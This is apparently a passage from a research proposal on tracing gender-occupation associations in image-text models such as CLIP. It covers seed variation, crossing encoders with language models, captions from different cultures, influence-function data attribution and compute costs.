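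The experiment needs several models at each share, trained with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the training data. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, the effect size for the association of musical instruments and weapons with pleasantness averaged 0.108 across embeddings trained on the same Wikipedia text. The standard deviation between runs was 0.213, so a single run could easily have reversed the result. If the gap for "nurse" had a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs (an invented figure), the difference between one model at 50% and one at 60% would have a standard error of 0.42, about the size of the predicted effect. Ten models at each share would reduce the standard error to 0.13.

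### The same pictures without captions

Santurkar and colleagues provide the closest precedent for comparing training with and without captions. They used the same images and image encoder to train CLIP and SimCLR, which learns by matching altered versions of a picture.

They also altered the images in the same ways for CLIP and SimCLR, such as by flipping, blurring and changing colours. When they only resized and cropped the images, as CLIP's developers had done, average accuracy on new tasks fell by 10% for CLIP and by 50% for SimCLR. Someone comparing released models could therefore mistake the effect of different image alterations for an effect of captions. Even in this study, the two models differ in other ways, since CLIP needs a text encoder and compares each image with half as many wrong answers.

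Two newer studies trained larger pairs of models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and the image-only method DINO on the same 10 million web images. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, did the same with 2 billion images and models of up to 7 billion parameters. All three studies compared the models' performance but not their associations with men and women. Sirotkin and colleagues tested associations in image-only models but had no matching models trained on captions.

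The missing step is to run the same association tests on both models in a pair. Because the image-only model doesn't process text, the tests would have to use pictures, such as photos of hospital wards and offices without people. If both models link wards with women equally strongly, captions are unnecessary for that part of the association.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that DINO responds more to colours and styles, while CLIP responds more to objects and text in the image. An image-only model like DINO could therefore look more biased just because the test photographs of one group are darker. Repeating each test with the pixels randomly shuffled, as Sirotkin and colleagues did, would help identify such results.

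### Combine encoders and language models

To separate an image encoder's influence from a language model's, researchers have to vary both. Ramos and colleagues connected ten encoders to one language model, and Fan and colleagues also kept the language model fixed when they compared encoders. An experiment could instead pair each of four encoders with each of four language models, then train all 16 combined systems on the same data.

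The encoders should differ in a known way, ideally because they come from the caption-editing experiment. Otherwise they may all share the association, as the ten encoders probably did. The invented numbers below show how many percentage points more often each of four systems labels female doctors "nurse" than it does male doctors.

| | Language model 1 | Language model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on original captions | 30 | 42 |
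| Encoder trained on balanced captions | 22 | 34 |

Here the captions make a difference of 8 points with either language model, and the choice of language model makes a difference of 12 points with either set of captions. If the last figure were 42 instead of 34, balanced captions would help only with the first language model. An experiment with just one language model could not show that the effect of captions depends on the language model.

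Researchers can use the same systems to test the effect of later training. Fan and colleagues first trained only the connector, then the connector and the language model together, with the encoder frozen throughout. Researchers could save a copy of the model after each stage and after safety training, then ask every copy the same questions. They should include indirect tasks such as writing stories, because a refusal to answer a direct question can hide an association. They should also test each language model on text alone, before and after it is trained on images.

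### Captions from different cultures

If models learn cultural associations from captions, models trained on captions from different cultures should differ in the same way as the people who wrote the captions. The nearest precedent is *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), which compares the biases of multilingual CLIP models across languages. It lists web data in each language, machine translation errors, and grammar as possible sources of the models' stereotypes.

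Only the web data reflect what people in a culture think. Someone writing a caption in Spanish has to call a nurse "enfermera" or "enfermero", so the caption includes the nurse's gender whatever the writer believes. Translating all captions into English removes this difference, but a translation program may insert "she" where the original had no pronoun, so people who speak both languages should check a sample of the translations.

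The proposed design also separates the effect of captions from that of pictures. People from two cultures would each describe photographs from both cultures, which gives four training sets. The model's associations should match the writers' culture if captions matter most, or the culture photographed if pictures do. Researchers shouldn't filter the pairs with CLIP, because it favours English captions and Western websites.

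The surveys must measure the same thing as the test. If a survey asks whether men make better political leaders, the test could compare photographs of men and women with phrases about good leaders. Researchers should write down the expected order of the cultures before training. A random order would match the surveys one time in six with three cultures, but only one time in 120 with five. A mismatch would still be hard to interpret, because people who publish captioned pictures may hold different views from those who answer surveys.

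### Trace an association to training examples

Data attribution works in the opposite direction. It starts with a model's output and estimates which training examples caused it. For bias, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* defines the contribution of a document *p* as a difference:

$$\Delta_p B = B(w) - B(\tilde{w})$$

Here *B* is the effect size of an embedding association test, *w* is the original embedding, and $\tilde{w}$ is the embedding that would result from training without *p*. Retraining for every document would take too long, so the method uses an influence function, a formula that estimates how the trained parameters would shift if an example were missing.

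The researchers checked their estimates of how removing documents would change bias by removing sets of documents and retraining with several seeds. The estimates predicted the actual changes with an *r²* of at least 0.985. Many of the *New York Times* articles that most strengthened the link between men and science, including obituaries, were about male scientists and engineers. Removing the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the collection, cut the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11 in word2vec, a different embedding algorithm from the one used to select them.

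Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. Counting words was also a poor way to find influential documents. In the Wikipedia text, removing ten articles chosen by the method reduced the effect size by 40%, while removing ten chosen by a PMI-based count reduced it by 4%. Editing only the captions that contain "nurse" may therefore miss important sources.

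But a few documents can change the score without changing the association much. Rare test words, such as "astronomy" and "hers", moved the most when the researchers removed documents. It would be safer to choose the documents with one list of words and measure the effect with another.

*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extends influence functions to tests unrelated to the training task, including bias tests. An attribution method for CLIP would need this extension because CLIP is trained to match images with text, not to produce a particular result on an association test.

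Recent methods for image generators mostly explain individual pictures. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, make a model forget one generated picture, then look for the training images it now handles worse. To check the method, for each generated picture they removed the highest-ranked images from a collection of about 100,000 and trained a new model from scratch, which they call the "gold standard" test.

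Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, developed a method called TID and a faster one, TIDE, which is trained to imitate TID and takes only milliseconds per picture. For each generated picture, they removed the 2% of training images ranked highest, retrained the model and generated the picture again from the same random noise. They then scored how clearly the changes exceeded those after random removal, from 0.5 for no difference to 1 for complete separation. On MSCOCO, the only one of their three collections with captions, TID scored 0.783 and TIDE 0.748. Choosing images that look similar according to DINO scored 0.731, slightly below both.

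*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares small patches of a generated picture with patches of the training images, without using the model. This is useful when a company keeps its model secret but the training images are available. But if two models trained on the same collection produced the same picture, the method would give identical scores for both, even if they had learned from different examples in that collection.

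Retraining without the examples remains the stronger test because attribution can miss an effect that many similar examples produce together. If 10,000 similar pictures link nurses with women, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them could eliminate the association. Many attribution methods estimate a group's effect by adding up individual scores, which works badly when the examples are redundant.

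Researchers could combine the two approaches by using attribution to find the pairs that contribute most to CLIP's gap for "nurse", then removing those pairs and retraining with several seeds. As a control, they could remove the same number of randomly chosen pairs and retrain. If most of the influential captions did not contain "nurse", this would support the idea that associations spread through related words.

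### Cost and scale

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained their models in three days on four GPUs. If each model takes that long, training 40 models, with ten seeds for each of four shares of women in the training data, would occupy the same GPUs for 120 days. A university could do this, but each model would process 200 million examples, compared with 12.8 billion for the original CLIP.

A small collection may also have too few captions that mention nurses. At the rate found in LAION-400M, 10 million pairs would include only about 470 captions with both "nurse" and a gendered pronoun. Researchers can insert an invented word as often as they like, but to study real occupations they would have to add pairs or choose more common words.

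Results from small models can reverse at larger scale. Santurkar and colleagues found that captions made image representations less useful for new tasks when the training set was small, and more useful when it was large. The switch came at about 50,000 images for MSCOCO and 500,000 for a collection from Flickr. In Fan and colleagues' tests, image-only models kept improving with size and, at 5 billion parameters, overtook CLIP in average accuracy on questions about pictures. Hall and colleagues found that amplification rose when a classifier was either too small or too large. The slope of the line for "nurse" could also depend on scale, so researchers should measure it at several sizes before applying the result to commercial models.

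Random assignment removes proxies for an invented word, but no one can list all the proxies for a real occupation, such as cockpits for pilots. Larger models won't solve this problem. A gap that survives editing the training data is weak evidence against data transmission, because proxies left in the data could have produced it.

Briefly training a large released model on edited captions would take less compute than training one from scratch. But associations between gender and occupation changed only gradually in Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' models, so a small effect after brief training would not rule out a large one from full pretraining.
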